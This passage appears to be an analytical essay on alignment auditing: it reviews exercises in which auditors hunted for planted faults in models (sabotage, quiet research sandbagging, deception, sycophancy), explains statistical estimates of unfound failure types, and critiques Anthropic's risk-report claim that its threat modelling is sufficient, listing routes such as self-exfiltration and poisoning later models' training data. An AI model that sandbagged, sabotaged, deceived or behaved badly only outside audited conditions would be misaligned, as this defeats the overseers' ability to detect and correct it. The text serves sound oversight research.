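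The experiment is more informative about how searches fail. In one comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor summaries of conversations that the first version of Petri had produced with its standard seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. The auditor's overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. It identified models that give way to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The summaries narrowed the search. Auditors that read them asked the faulty model about a third as many questions, and half of these auditors used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

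Auditors also misinterpreted evidence they already had. One of the faulty models became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this plainly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy, and more transcripts would not have prevented that mistake.

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its audits caught the planted faults in every exercise before the latest, but the detailed results are more mixed. In one set of tests, an automated auditor identified seven of ten odd behaviours. One of the three it missed, in which the model quietly put too little effort into research, was relevant to the risks in the report. With only ten cases, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. In the release example, a test needed a sensitivity of at least 62 per cent to have any practical value, and ten cases are too few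 to tell whether this auditor meets that threshold.

In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of the two sound ones. But Anthropic had not trained those three to avoid detection. In a third exercise, a short review found worrying deception in four models with subtle faults, and milder problems in the four comparison models. Anthropic made a serious effort to conceal the fault in only one of the earlier exercises.

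The model that the audit missed in the latest exercise misbehaved only in circumstances the audit didn't create, though Anthropic's routine monitoring detected its behaviour. Anthropic says that a real model with this fault would do no harm inside the company as long as staff kept using it in the same way. That is fair, but staff often adopt new tools, and each change could create the circumstances that trigger the fault. Such an audit result should therefore describe the use it covers, and a big change in use is a reason to repeat the audit.

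### Estimating how much is left

A team that has searched a model for failures can estimate how many kinds of failure it hasn't found. It can use the same mathematics that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species in a forest are missing from their samples.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of types seen only once divided by the total number of failures. If a search finds 400 failures of 30 types, 12 of which have appeared only once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3 per cent. If one of those 400 failures is picked at random, the chance that it differs in type from all the others is 12 in 400, because only 12 failures are the sole example of their type. The chance that the 401st failure will be of a new type is about the same.

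This estimate can help a team decide whether to keep searching. If an expert needs an hour to confirm each failure, finding the next new type will take about 33 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an unseen type could be, which the estimate doesn't measure.

The 3 per cent also doesn't show how many types are left to find. There could be one that makes up 3 per cent of all failures, or 30 that make up 0.1 per cent each. The statistician Anne Chao worked out a rough minimum, which is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number of types seen twice. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, the minimum is 144/12, or 12 more types.

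Both figures depend on how the team sorts its failures. If it reclassifies seven of the 12 single cases as variants of common types, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 3 to 1.25 per cent with no new testing, so a team should settle its sorting rules before it counts.

Biologists use another method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers later used it to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed in a program. Suppose two teams search a model independently. The first finds 40 types of failure and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's types. If it also found half of all the types that exist, the total is 60. The general formula is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number both found.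 Together the teams found 50 types, so an estimated ten remain unfound.

The calculation gives too low an estimate if both teams miss the same types of failure. Suppose both test only in English, and the model has 40 further types of failure that occur only in other languages. The teams will still find 40 and 30 types, with 20 in common, and estimate that ten are unseen, when the real number is 50. Good–Turing has the same weakness. A type of failure that a search can't produce will never be among those seen once, so the 3 per cent applies only to more searching of the same kind.

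The estimate can be badly wrong even if each team has some chance of finding every type. Suppose there are 100 types, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 70 hard ones. On average each team finds 34, and 25 of these are found by both, so the estimate is 34 × 34/25, or about 46. The teams have found 43 between them, so they will conclude that about three are left, when there are actually 57.

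If the teams divide the work, the estimate is too high instead of too low. When one team tests only coding and the other only conversation, they may find two types in common instead of 20, and the formula gives a total of 600. The method needs two teams that search the same areas using different methods. They could use different models as auditors, or one team could use automated audits while the other interviews users.

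Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts shows how a perfect overlap between searches can be misleading. The scan found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4/4 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But the scan was not independent of the earlier searches, and its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The result is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those transcripts, but it provides hardly any evidence about misbehaviour that needs no internet connection.

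Auditors can also estimate how many faults remain by planting some and seeing what share of them is found, which software engineers call error seeding. Suppose auditors find half of the planted faults and 15 unplanted ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there are 30 unplanted faults in total, and 15 remain. But if auditors find only 22 per cent of the unplanted faults, the rate for the hardest AuditBench models, the total is about 68. All these methods are most useful as warnings. If the teams' findings hardly overlap, or new types of fault keep appearing, the search is clearly unfinished, but a low estimate of what remains may mean only that the searchers think alike.

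### Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report examines eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing bad safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Even if the risk from all eight were low, an unlisted ninth route could make the total risk high. Claim 7 of the report, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is meant to rule out that possibility.

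METR (2026) counts eight routes in Anthropic's February report, while the April report on Mythos Preview had six. The April report left out routes that depend on use outside the company, because few outsiders had access to the model. That reason is sensible, but it means somebody has to reconsider the list whenever a model's use changes.

In April, Anthropic called its six routes "sufficiently representative" of the risks, which is a weaker claim than that the list is complete. On this reading, an unlisted route does not refute the claim if the defences against the listed routes would also stop it. There is some evidence that they would. Anthropic's monitors check for general signs of trouble, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or trying to avoid observation, as well as for the eight routes. The monitoring also caught the latest planted fault, which the audit had missed.

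Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the list is useful but rejects Claim 7. He argues that handling eight known dangers is good evidence about an unknown one only if the eight are like a "held out test set", meaning that nobody had them in mind when designing the defences. Anthropic wrote its list and then explained how it would handle each item, so its success with those items is weak evidence about others. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic didn't notice for months that models in its tests could reach the internet. He would like its monitors to flag anything unexplained, even if it matches no known danger, which seems an easy way to rely less on the list.

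The August report also describes a danger that Anthropic had failed to list. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, and says that Anthropic has raised its earlier estimate of the risk as a result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap was on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate the replies. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it now thinks that similar unknown problems are more likely. This doesn't refute Claim 7, which concerns misalignment and not weapons, but the same company drew up both lists within months of each other, and one had a large omission.

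A single surprise could not refute Claim 7, because the claim is only that the remaining risk is low. A plausible route to catastrophe would refute it if the route were missing from the list and the existing defences would fail to stop it. Anthropic could look for such a route by asking outsiders to write their own lists without seeing the company's. Suppose they name 12 routes, including six of Anthropic's eight. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is then 8 × 12/6, or 16 routes, of which the two lists together contain 14. This estimate is probably too low, because people who worry about AI catastrophes tend to read the same papers and so list the same routes.

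The six new routes would be more useful than the estimate, because Anthropic could simulate them against its unchanged defences and see whether any got through. If one did, the company would know that the eight routes were not representative. If the defences stopped all six, they would have passed a small version of the held-out test Mowshowitz asks for. That result would still be compatible with defences that fail against up to 39 per cent of such routes (the 95 per cent upper bound).

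Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have been asked to search for unlisted risks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports but has not yet done so. If it does, the reviewers should write down their own list of routes to harm before they read Anthropic's.
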